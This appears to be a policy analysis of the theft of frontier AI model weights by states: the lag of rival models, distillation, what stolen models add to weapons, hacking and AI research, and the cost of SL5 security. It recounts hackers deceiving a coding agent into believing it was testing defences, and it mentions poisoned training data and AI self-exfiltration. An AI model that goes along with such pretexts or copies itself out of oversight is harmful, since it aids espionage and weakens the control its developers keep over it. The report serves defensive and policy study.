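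*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, whose builders did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. GPT-6 Astra, released within six months of Sol, succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did too, at a median cost of $168. The test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra initial access. Still, a state with Sol instead of Astra would have been only months behind, but would have failed to take over the network. The value of a head start therefore depends on whether an important ability appears during those months.

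### How much distillation explains

Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones yet stay close behind. American officials say distillation is much of the reason, and a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI described it as the core of six Chinese firms' strategy. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's published figures. Anthropic says four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Intermediaries relayed the requests and hid their origin. The Chinese company MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

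Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but the American complaint is about false accounts and breaches of the developers' terms.

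The timing doesn't fit the official's account well. SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index puts the best Chinese model 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, three points behind in January 2025 and about nine behind in November 2025. The earliest distillation campaigns the advisory can establish date from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap then grew during them. The most active distillers don't have the best models either. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by May. These counts are Anthropic's own, cover different periods and leave out other companies' models, so they aren't conclusive. SCSP cautions that benchmark data can't separate Chinese firms' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

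Distillation probably explains more about which skills followers acquire. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a firm that trains its model on Claude's answers will get few examples of hacking. The British and American testers had switched off the filters on the American models, so they saw skills that customers almost never see. This is a hypothesis, and a lack of training in exploits at Moonshot would also explain the result. If the hypothesis is right, followers should also lag further in biology than on general tests, because the American models CAISI tested refused more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. Followers would then be furthest behind in the dangerous skills that developers guard most carefully, and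 stolen weights would be worth more than a general index suggests.

### Training costs and chips

The cost of training a model to a given level falls every year as chips improve and developers find better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. More organisations can afford any particular level of ability (the access effect), and each organisation gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The leaders benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone and have the most to spend, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, even as their capabilities from last year spread quickly.

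A rough model shows how long the followers should take. Suppose the leader trains with k times as much computing power as the follower. Both increase their computing power by a factor g every year, and better methods make each unit of it e times as effective. The follower then matches the leader's present model after

log k ÷ log (g × e) years.

Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and Ord cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. Together, these increase effective compute about 20-fold a year. A leader with ten times the follower's computing power would then be about nine months ahead, and one with twenty times as much would be a year ahead.

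A tenfold gap in computing power is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger still. The nine-month lag this implies is close to CAISI's estimate of eight but longer than most of the others. Something else must be helping the followers or making them look closer than they are. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that went into GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the general index, against GPT-5's 150. In that time, efficiency improving at fourfold a year would have roughly halved the computing power needed, which leaves a factor of about six to explain. Distillation, clever engineering and practice on public benchmarks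 may each account for part of it, and so may an error in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

Chips also limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, and so how fast it finds better methods. China has far fewer chips than the United States. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects export controls and the crackdown on distillation to leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months under tighter policies. In the rough model, an 18-month lead would require the leader to have nearly 90 times the follower's computing power. Chip controls alone are unlikely to create that large an advantage. A lead that long would also require less distillation and fewer leaks, so that the follower's methods improved more slowly than the leader's.

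### Leaked know-how

A follower that learns the leader's algorithmic secrets can skip much of the research behind them. In the rough model, if the leader alone knows a trick that makes training three times as efficient, it in effect has three times as much computing power, which puts it another 4.4 months ahead until the trick leaks.

Most know-how probably spreads without espionage. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and releases an impressive model, and the others work out how it did so. OpenAI released its first reasoning model on September 12, 2024. It had already published research that hinted at the approach and hired a researcher known for similar work, and by the middle of that year every major laboratory was publishing on related methods. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's R1 came within about 12 points of OpenAI's model four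 months after its release, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025. Seeing that the approach worked must have helped, because every laboratory then knew where to put its limited computing power.

Brundage proposes guarding the weights closely and letting most algorithmic secrets leak. Every secret that reaches a rival shortens how long the weights are worth guarding, so a developer that follows this proposal can expect a shorter lead. The proposal may still be right, because algorithmic secrets are so hard to keep.

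### Why the lag is not fixed

Rivals' current lag behind the frontier came about under today's security. If insiders have passed on training methods, or a state has already stolen weights without anyone noticing, those leaks helped shorten it. People who think strong security achieves too little usually take the lag as given, but if such leaks happened, the short lag is partly a result of weak security and can't count as an independent reason for keeping security weak.

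Release policy also affects the lag, because a follower can distil a model only once it has access to it. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, other firms had fewer chances to copy its capabilities. Restricting access should lengthen the lag, but it also makes stealing the weights one of the few ways to get the capability early. A developer that withholds a dangerous model without better protecting its weights therefore gives states a stronger reason to steal them.

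Followers can change the lag even faster by deciding whether to publish their models. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, but some already seem to be keeping their strongest ones private. By Raschka's measure, a country without advanced laboratories of its own was 93 days behind the frontier on December 3. It would have been 177 days behind if Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro and no other Chinese open-weight model had been better than Amazon's Ergo. China's government might have lost nothing, since it could still have gotten the model from Moonshot. For North Korea, the value of a stolen frontier model, measured in months gained, would have nearly doubled.

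## What a state can do with a few months' head start

How much a state gains from those months depends on what it uses the stolen model for. Suppose the model lets a team work M times as fast, and the state would have had an equally good model L months later without stealing one. In L months, an unaided team does L months' work. With the model, the same work takes L ÷ M months. After that the state has such a model either way, so the theft brings the end of a long project forward by

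L × (1 − 1/M) months.

If stealing a model gives a state a six-month head start and the model doubles its team's speed, the theft saves the team three months. A model that makes the team a hundred times as fast saves just under six. The theft can't save more time than the head start, as long as the state would have caught up without it. Weapons work, hacking and AI research differ in how close they come to that limit, and in how much harm a state can do with the time it saves.

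### Weapons programmes

A weapons programme takes years to obtain materials, build plants and run tests, and advice speeds up only some of this. British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos and went home knowing a great deal about how they worked. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, and it needed much of that time to build reactors and other plants.

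A model can speed up the part of the work that consists of reading, calculating, planning and working out why something failed. If that part takes up a share a of the programme's time during the head start, and the model makes it m times as fast, the formula becomes

L × a × (1 − 1/m) months.

Suppose a stolen model can speed up only 20% of the work in a weapons programme, because most of the work is building a plant, and that it doubles the pace of that 20%. A six-month head start then brings the weapon forward by 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If the programme is still at the design stage, the model might speed up 80% of the work, and tripling the pace of that part would save just over three months. These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much AI speeds up a state's weapons programme.

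A state gains most from stealing a model when its specialists are stuck on a problem they could not solve without it. The theft then saves the full six months the state would otherwise wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. It may save more, because open-weight models seem likely to lag further behind in weapons science than in general ability. Advice may also make up a larger share of the work in biological programmes than in nuclear ones, because biological programmes need smaller plants.

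Stolen knowledge can matter far more to a thief that has no other way of getting it. In late 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, went home with designs for uranium enrichment equipment. Pakistan still needed about another decade to be able to build a bomb, but it might have needed much longer without the designs, which were unlikely to be published. Stealing a model would have a comparable effect only if the state would never have gained the capability another way. That could happen if developers kept their most dangerous models private permanently and the state had no strong laboratory of its own.

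Stealing model weights lets a state that would catch up anyway get a weapon sooner, but it doesn't determine whether the state gets one. The state keeps the time it saved but gains no more. Even a few weeks or months could matter a great deal if a war, or an attack on the weapons programme's plants, came during that time.

### Cyber operations

Hackers can use a better model on the day they get it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at only a few points. The group broke into a small number of its targets. The model invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work.

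They did all this through commercial accounts, after falsely telling the model that it was testing defences. A state therefore doesn't need stolen weights to use a closed model for hacking. But Anthropic caught the group because the model was running on its service. A state with its own copy could do the same work without the deception, and the developer wouldn't see how the model was being used.

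Defenders can use the same months to find and repair flaws that attackers would exploit. Anthropic tried to give them that chance in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and initially giving about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, which it described as a step toward a durable advantage for defenders. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

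On June 9, two months after the restricted launch, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that when the company compared Fable with its own model on 80 coding tasks, some of them related to security, the safeguards passed 13 to the weaker model and Fable refused one more. Someone who had stolen the weights would have had the stronger model for every task.

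Three days after the release, the American government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos on June 26, and Fable returned to international users on July 1 with tighter safeguards. Many defenders in allied countries therefore lost nearly three weeks of access, while the order would have had no effect on anyone using a stolen copy.

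Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined hacking software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups used the most prominent of these tools. The rise began about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which fits the four to seven months that AISI had described as time for defenders to prepare.

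### What the delay achieved

The best measurement is in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. Relative to the firms without access, those with it more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who sell their findings to the firms, reported about half as many flaws in the code of firms with access and more in other companies' code. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms that never had the model.

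The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. Most of the fall could reflect the larger number of disclosures. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share falls by 60%. Early access seems to have helped defenders fix many more flaws before attackers used them, without reducing the attacks already happening. The data might also miss flaws that a state exploited in secret.

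Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, or 12%. At the average pace of the first seven months, fixing the rest would take about four years, although the pace had been rising. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a lower count of 217 fixes from a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic says developers sometimes repair flaws without announcing it, which makes fixes hard to count.

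The shortage of people to check and repair the flaws explains much of the delay. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. More time would have helped them, but so would more staff. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, doubts there was much of an advantage to protect. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details needed to check its figures. Anthropic says models already on sale to the public can find large numbers of flaws, though it considers Mythos Preview better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

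A state that had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have searched for the same flaws as the defenders. VulnCheck found that developers had fixed 18 of Anthropic's published findings before Anthropic reported them, so independent searchers do find the same flaws. A state running the same model would presumably find them more often. The state could have ignored the big technology firms and concentrated on the thousands of unfixed flaws in open-source software.

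Fixing software can also help attackers for a time, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox from published fixes. A defender who uses a head start to fix software is therefore safe only once users have installed the fix.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC found even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which a fix already existed. The NCSC also found nothing new in the weaknesses behind the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A stolen frontier model adds little against targets with such basic gaps. It matters more against well-defended targets, and GPT-6 Astra's success against the hardened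 Zero Energy network suggests that good practice alone may soon protect them less.

The NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them, but only if they invest in doing so. If they do, a thief's advantage should fade as they repair flaws and get equally good models. The damage done in the meantime may last much longer. Repairing a flaw doesn't bring back files stolen through it, and a hacker who used it to install a backdoor may still have access for years.

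### AI research

A thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to build better models, which could speed up its research further. In Banerjee's example, where the model makes research five times faster, a thief with a six-month head start would do 24 more months' worth of research than it would have without the model. The thief keeps what it learns even after rivals have equally good models. For example, if it finds a better training method, it can use that method for every model it trains afterwards.

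The gain is smaller when measured in calendar time. If the stolen model lets the state work five times as fast for six months, the state gains 24 extra months' worth of research. But if it would have had an equally good model after those six months anyway, it could then have done that research in under five months. Even if progress is self-reinforcing, the theft at best puts the state where it would have been six months later. While progress is accelerating, though, the same six months bring a larger gain in ability each year.

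A state that steals the leader's best model and does its own research with it might also overtake the leader, especially if the leader has slowed down for safety. Distilling released models and imitating published methods can only help it catch up. If the first country to reach some level of AI could stop others from following, a few months might decide who leads for good. This is the main reason to worry more about the theft of a model that can do research than of one that only gives good advice.

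Two things make such an outcome harder. First, Google argues that much of the speed-up comes from the systems and working methods around the model. A developer's research agents can draw on its code, its records of past experiments and its tools for running new ones, none of which are in the weights file. Second, Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it judges how dangerous its models are by how much they speed up its own research. By that reasoning, the developer's speed-up is a rough ceiling on the thief's.

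A few months' head start would help some states much more than others. A country with no advanced laboratory would have to build a whole research system around the stolen model, and the head start might be over before it finished. A leading Chinese laboratory already has such a system and could put the stolen model into it. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model suggests that switching need not take long, although sending requests to a different model is easier than reorganising research.

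The other obstacle is computing power. A model may write code and propose ideas quickly, but the laboratory still has to run experiments on its chips. The table shows what happens during a six-month head start if the model makes everything except the experiments ten times as fast.

| Share of research time spent on experiments | Overall speed | Extra research done in six months | Calendar time saved |
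|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 26 months | 4.9 months |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 4.9 months | 2.7 months |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 1.3 months | 1.1 months |

A laboratory with few chips waits longer for its experiments, so it is probably closer to the bottom row than the laboratory it stole from. A good enough model might partly make up for the shortage of chips by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. The table leaves out that effect, which could be large for a model that does research better than people.

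### The hardware needed

Moonshot has published the size of Kimi K3, so the model is a useful guide to what a thief would need to run a very large one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. The next token may require different ones, so all of them have to stay in the chips' fast memory. The AI chipmaker AMD (2026) puts the stored weights at 1.56 terabytes.

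Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run the model. Hyperstack, which rents out computing power, explains that the model runs more efficiently on large groups of closely connected chips. Northflank (2026) notes that the recommendation is for production use and that Moonshot has published no minimum. AMD ran the model on only eight of its MI355X accelerators, with the weights taking up about two thirds of their memory. It tested this setup on 1,319 school mathematics problems but made no claims about speed. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how another user got the model working on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

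Sixty-four accelerators would probably be plenty for a weapons programme. In the programme described earlier, 300 specialists each ask 100 questions a day and get answers of 100,000 tokens, so the model would have to produce about 35,000 tokens a second. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the programme would need about 7 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixty-four of AMD's chips have a theoretical peak of about 6.5 × 10^17, so the programme would use roughly 1% of that. Chips fall well short of their peak when they generate text, but this leaves a wide margin.

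Hacking can be cheap too. A 100-million-token attempt to hack AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. A state attacking thousands of targets at once would need more hardware, but still far less than a leading AI company.

AI research takes far more computing power than running a model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026. It costs $3 billion to $5 billion, draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and has more than 1,500 times the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run capable models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million. Almost any state with a serious weapons programme could afford that, and export controls are unlikely to stop someone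 from obtaining 64 chips.

The thief also needs software that can run the model. The user with the H200 chips found that one widely used program worked, another failed because of a memory bug, and most of the official instructions were written for newer hardware. That model's developer wanted people to run it and had written code to help them. Someone who steals a closed model gets no instructions unless they steal those too. Skilled engineers could probably solve the problem, but any weeks they spend on it shorten the head start.

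### Soviet atomic espionage

The best-documented case of a state stealing knowledge for a weapons programme is the Soviet Union's theft of American and British atomic secrets in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked for Britain, began passing secrets to the Soviets in 1941 and later joined the British team at Los Alamos. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also supplied information from Los Alamos. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed them reports about the project and small samples of uranium.

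The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. In its 1951 report *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who had Soviet sources that the committee never saw, estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they saved it one to two years. Both are estimates of what would have happened without the spies, so their agreement is only moderately reassuring. The committee did not yet know about Hall, and it treated the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who had moved to the Soviet Union, as a spy, which nobody has proved.

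Spying saved the Soviets a modest amount of time, given how much the spies delivered. The Soviets had the bomb's design four years before they exploded one, and spent most of those years getting uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium. Their first production reactor did not start until June 1948. They tested the bomb about 14 months later, once the plants had made enough plutonium.

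Uranium was so scarce that finding some in Germany may have helped the Soviet project almost as much as the spies did. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide there. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, later reckoned that this saved about a year in building the production reactor. Soviet scientists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own. Holloway's estimate is consistent with the Soviet Union having a bomb by about 1951 even without the spies.

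The Soviet case supports the argument that materials and plants limit what a weapons programme can do with stolen knowledge. It also shows how saving a modest amount of time might matter. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. If the test had come 18 months later, in early 1951, Stalin would have made that decision without a bomb. Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced him, but a delay can be important if a state makes a decision like that during it.

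The comparison is much weaker for hacking and AI research. Fuchs's description was useless until the Soviets had built reactors, whereas a stolen model is a finished product that runs on a few servers. The Soviets also had to check the spies' reports, partly because they feared deception, and Kurchatov had his scientists repeat much of the work. A thief can test a stolen model on problems whose answers it knows and find out within days how good the model is.

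The Soviets also had fewer other ways to get what they stole than a state stealing an AI model would. The American government published a general account of its project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, and it helped Soviet scientists. But nobody published the bomb's design, and no company sold access to a bomb, so spies could save the Soviets a year or more. A single theft can't save that much time for a state that would have an equally good AI model in six months anyway.

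Atomic secrets also became outdated more slowly than stolen models do. A bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1949, and would have been just as destructive if the plants had taken another two years. A stolen model also keeps working, but within months it loses its advantage over the models everyone else can get. To keep that advantage, a state would need sources who kept supplying secrets for years, as Fuchs did, with some interruptions, until 1949.

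## What state-proof security costs and how long it takes to build

No AI developer can yet reliably stop a determined state from stealing its weights. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop states that use new methods of attack. The company left such states out of the scope of its defences. Building defences that could stop them would take years, and nobody has published a full estimate of the cost.

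### From SL3 to SL5

The upper security levels differ mainly in how completely they isolate the weights. SL3 leaves the weights on servers that connect to the company's other systems, and SL4 adds a hardware limit on outgoing data. SL5 removes every outside connection and requires vetting the chips as well as the staff.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and thought that achieving it would require help from national security agencies. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later explained in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* what governments could contribute. Their agencies can test defences with techniques that commercial testers can't reproduce. They also have technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, though the American government has sometimes declined to share it. Nevo thought that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against the most capable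 states, and that a data centre capable of this was unlikely without government support.

### What the SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan so far. It is a first draft, dated March and published in May, for an industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. The task force has more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft covers only measures that developers have to start years ahead. The task force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch it on within six months of deciding to.

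Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so nobody can write and run code on the spot. A larger network surrounds the enclaves, where researchers and AI systems do experiments. It can link several sites over encrypted lines but, like the enclaves, has no connection to the outside world.

Under SL5 as drafted, a developer therefore could not sell online access to a model whose weights it kept only on this network. Keeping a second copy outside the network to serve customers would give thieves an easier target. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to automating AI research, which might earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it. For a company that depends on sales, lost revenue could be the largest cost of SL5, unless it used SL5 only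 for unreleased models.

A cap on outgoing data is the last line of defence, and how tight it must be depends on the size of the file and how long the developer wants to protect the weights. Kimi K3's weights, for example, take up 1.56 terabytes. To keep a file of that size from leaving within six months, an enclave could send out at most about 99 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of plain text at four bytes each. To protect it for two years, the cap would be about 25 kilobytes a second, or some 6,000 tokens a second. The cap can therefore be less restrictive when rivals are close behind, because the weights need protecting for less time. Developers could also save capacity by sending out only a model's final answers and not the reasoning behind them.

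The cap might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives a day.

The rules for buildings and staff resemble those for American intelligence work. The secure areas have no windows, wireless devices or video calls, and shielding keeps electronic signals in. Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. They undergo a new background check every 13 months, and the rules restrict where they can work after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company's own checks are enough against states and leave open whether the government would have to take part.

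The chips will probably take the longest to develop. An AI chip would have to keep its host computer from accessing its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of these protections, but they rely partly on the host computer's processor and aren't meant to withstand physical attack. Chipmakers have to design these features in before manufacturing, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask well before then.

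Developers would also have to screen all incoming data for material planted to corrupt their models, which may not be possible. Thiergart and colleagues say today's best methods can't reliably detect such material when the attacker is sophisticated.

### The levels developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on how companies protect the models they use internally, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 by mid-2026, a year after Thiergart's guess of SL2 to SL3. Anthropic had at least one SL4 measure, which lets machines run only approved programs. It also capped outgoing data, but in its network equipment rather than in the dedicated hardware SL4 requires. OpenAI may have taken similar steps but has published less about them.

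These are outsiders' estimates based on what companies disclose. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, but the company redacted its caveats on six. Anthropic's stated aims also don't match SL3 exactly, because they exclude sophisticated insiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it defends against state-sponsored groups only when they use broad, untargeted techniques.

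Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing power from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers are improving faster than defences. As it blocks distillation and checks customers more strictly, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive relative to other ways of getting the model.

Simpler lapses still happen. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's models and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not get its weights.

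### What the security costs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the best-documented example of what security work requires, a company-wide push that didn't aim at SL5. The push began in early April, after the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for security and safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer.

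If all 150 engineers spent two and a half months on the project, it took about 31 engineer-years. At a guess of $1 million each, that is $31 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. The main loss was the research and products that Anthropic delayed, which it has not put a figure on. The project did not stop it from releasing Claude Fable 5 in June. The August report, which came after the project, shows that Anthropic was still not state-proof.

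| Cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hardening in spring 2026 | About 150 product engineers moved; most new features paused | Reported by the company |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's estimate, without a breakdown |
| Slower research | 50% | Brundage's hypothetical example |
| Working on an isolated network | None published | Anthropic is running tests |
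| Researchers who leave | None published | Brundage's concern |

Nevo's estimate of tens of billions is for government-owned facilities that companies would help to run. It doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre full of chips, which a developer would need anyway. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so the extra cost of security could be a small part of the total.

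The effect on research speed matters more, and nobody has published a measurement of it. Brundage mentions a 50% slowdown only as an example of what a company could not accept, and says most individual measures would slow work far less. The disruption would come from adopting them all at once. When fewer people can work with a model or know how it was made, fewer can spot mistakes or suggest improvements. Brundage also notes that employees already complain about company phones, and that a laboratory could lose researchers to a nearby competitor.

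How much slowdown a developer can afford depends on its lead. If its research runs slower by a fraction s while a rival keeps its pace, a lead of L months is gone after

L ÷ s months.

A 50% slowdown would use up a six-month lead in a year, while a 10% slowdown would take five years. A developer could accept a 10% slowdown for the few months when a particular model needs the most protection, but probably couldn't sustain a 50% slowdown for long.

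Anthropic may soon know more about how practical isolated networks are. In May, it wrote in its safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) that it doubted they were feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and was running real workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon, but it had not concentrated on the physical security that would go with them.

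Anthropic had planned to produce a first analysis of costs and timelines from the prototypes by mid-May. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company postponed this to the end of September so that the same people could work on more immediate improvements. Specialists' time was evidently a constraint as well as money. For now, preparing for the strongest states takes specialists away from closing gaps that weaker attackers could use.

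Some of the cost would fall if developers shared it. Brundage says that single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services, made companies safer and work easier. He wants governments to fund secure designs that every company could copy. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked joint public and private investment in AI security sixth in importance, partly because some measures are worth more to the public than to the company that pays for them. Nevo makes the same point about an intruder who tampers with a model to prepare for a war, which might not hurt the company's profits at all in peacetime.

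### Deciding before the lag is known

Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams, or speed it up dramatically, as soon as early 2027. It plans to finish a major round of security improvements by July 2027. SL5 will not be available before 2028 even if the task force meets its target. The first models that seem to need SL5 may therefore exist for a year or more without it.

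A developer that wants SL5 for its 2029 models has to order chips and plan buildings long before it knows how far its rivals will lag behind. The lag is three to eight months today. By 2029 it could have grown to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or shrunk to almost nothing.

Even the task force's six months from decision to full protection is long compared with the lag. Suppose a developer starts switching on SL5 only when it discovers that a finished model is dangerous, and that rivals are six months behind. By the time the protection works, they will have caught up. More generally, if switching on takes A months, the developer starts w months before the model is finished, and the lag is L months, SL5 protects the model for

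L − (A − w) months,

or not at all if that is negative. Starting more than A months early adds nothing. The table uses the task force's target of six months for A.

| Lag | Start when the model is finished | Start 3 months earlier | Start 6 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 18 months | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Starting late wastes a third of the value of protecting the weights if rivals are 18 months behind, and all of it if they are six months behind. In the six-month case, the developer would have to act on a forecast. OpenAI's framework allows for this, because its safeguards during development also cover models that the company only expects to reach the Critical level. Acting on forecasts would lead to some false alarms, each of which would slow research for months.

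### Building the option early

Given the uncertainty, Nevo proposes building the means of protection now and deciding later whether to use them. The tools don't slow developers down until they adopt them, while chips and buildings take years to produce, and that time can't be made up in a crisis. He would start with a study, then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch, and finally build full-scale ones. A pilot facility could also house a model found to be dangerous after training, though a thief might already have copied the weights by then.

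Early security work also has uses that don't depend on how far behind rivals are. The same controls can make it harder for a state to sabotage a model or for an AI system to copy itself out of the company, although the first draft from Thiergart and colleagues has no measures specifically to counter threats from AI systems.

The main argument against paying for the option is that it may be expensive. SL5 can start within six months only if the shielded buildings and special chips already exist, so developers must spend much of the money before anyone decides whether to start. If open-weight models kept catching up within a few months, these facilities might stand half used or serve as very expensive ordinary data centres. The draft standard could also change. For example, it is still unclear how the standard will treat links between sites, which affects where a developer should build and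 how large each site should be.

These objections apply more to full-scale construction than to the early steps. Asking chipmakers for security features, running pilots and measuring lost productivity cost far less than building a set of new data centres, and would inform the later decision. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies could also limit the expense by first giving stronger protection, at roughly SL4 or above, to internal models that are more dangerous than anything they have released. A thief is also least likely to find a substitute for those models.

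### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Strong security might do harm by encouraging states to race to very powerful AI. If a state can expect to steal whatever its rival builds, winning the race matters less to both of them. Once the weights are secure, the winner keeps its advantage for longer, so both have more reason to hurry.

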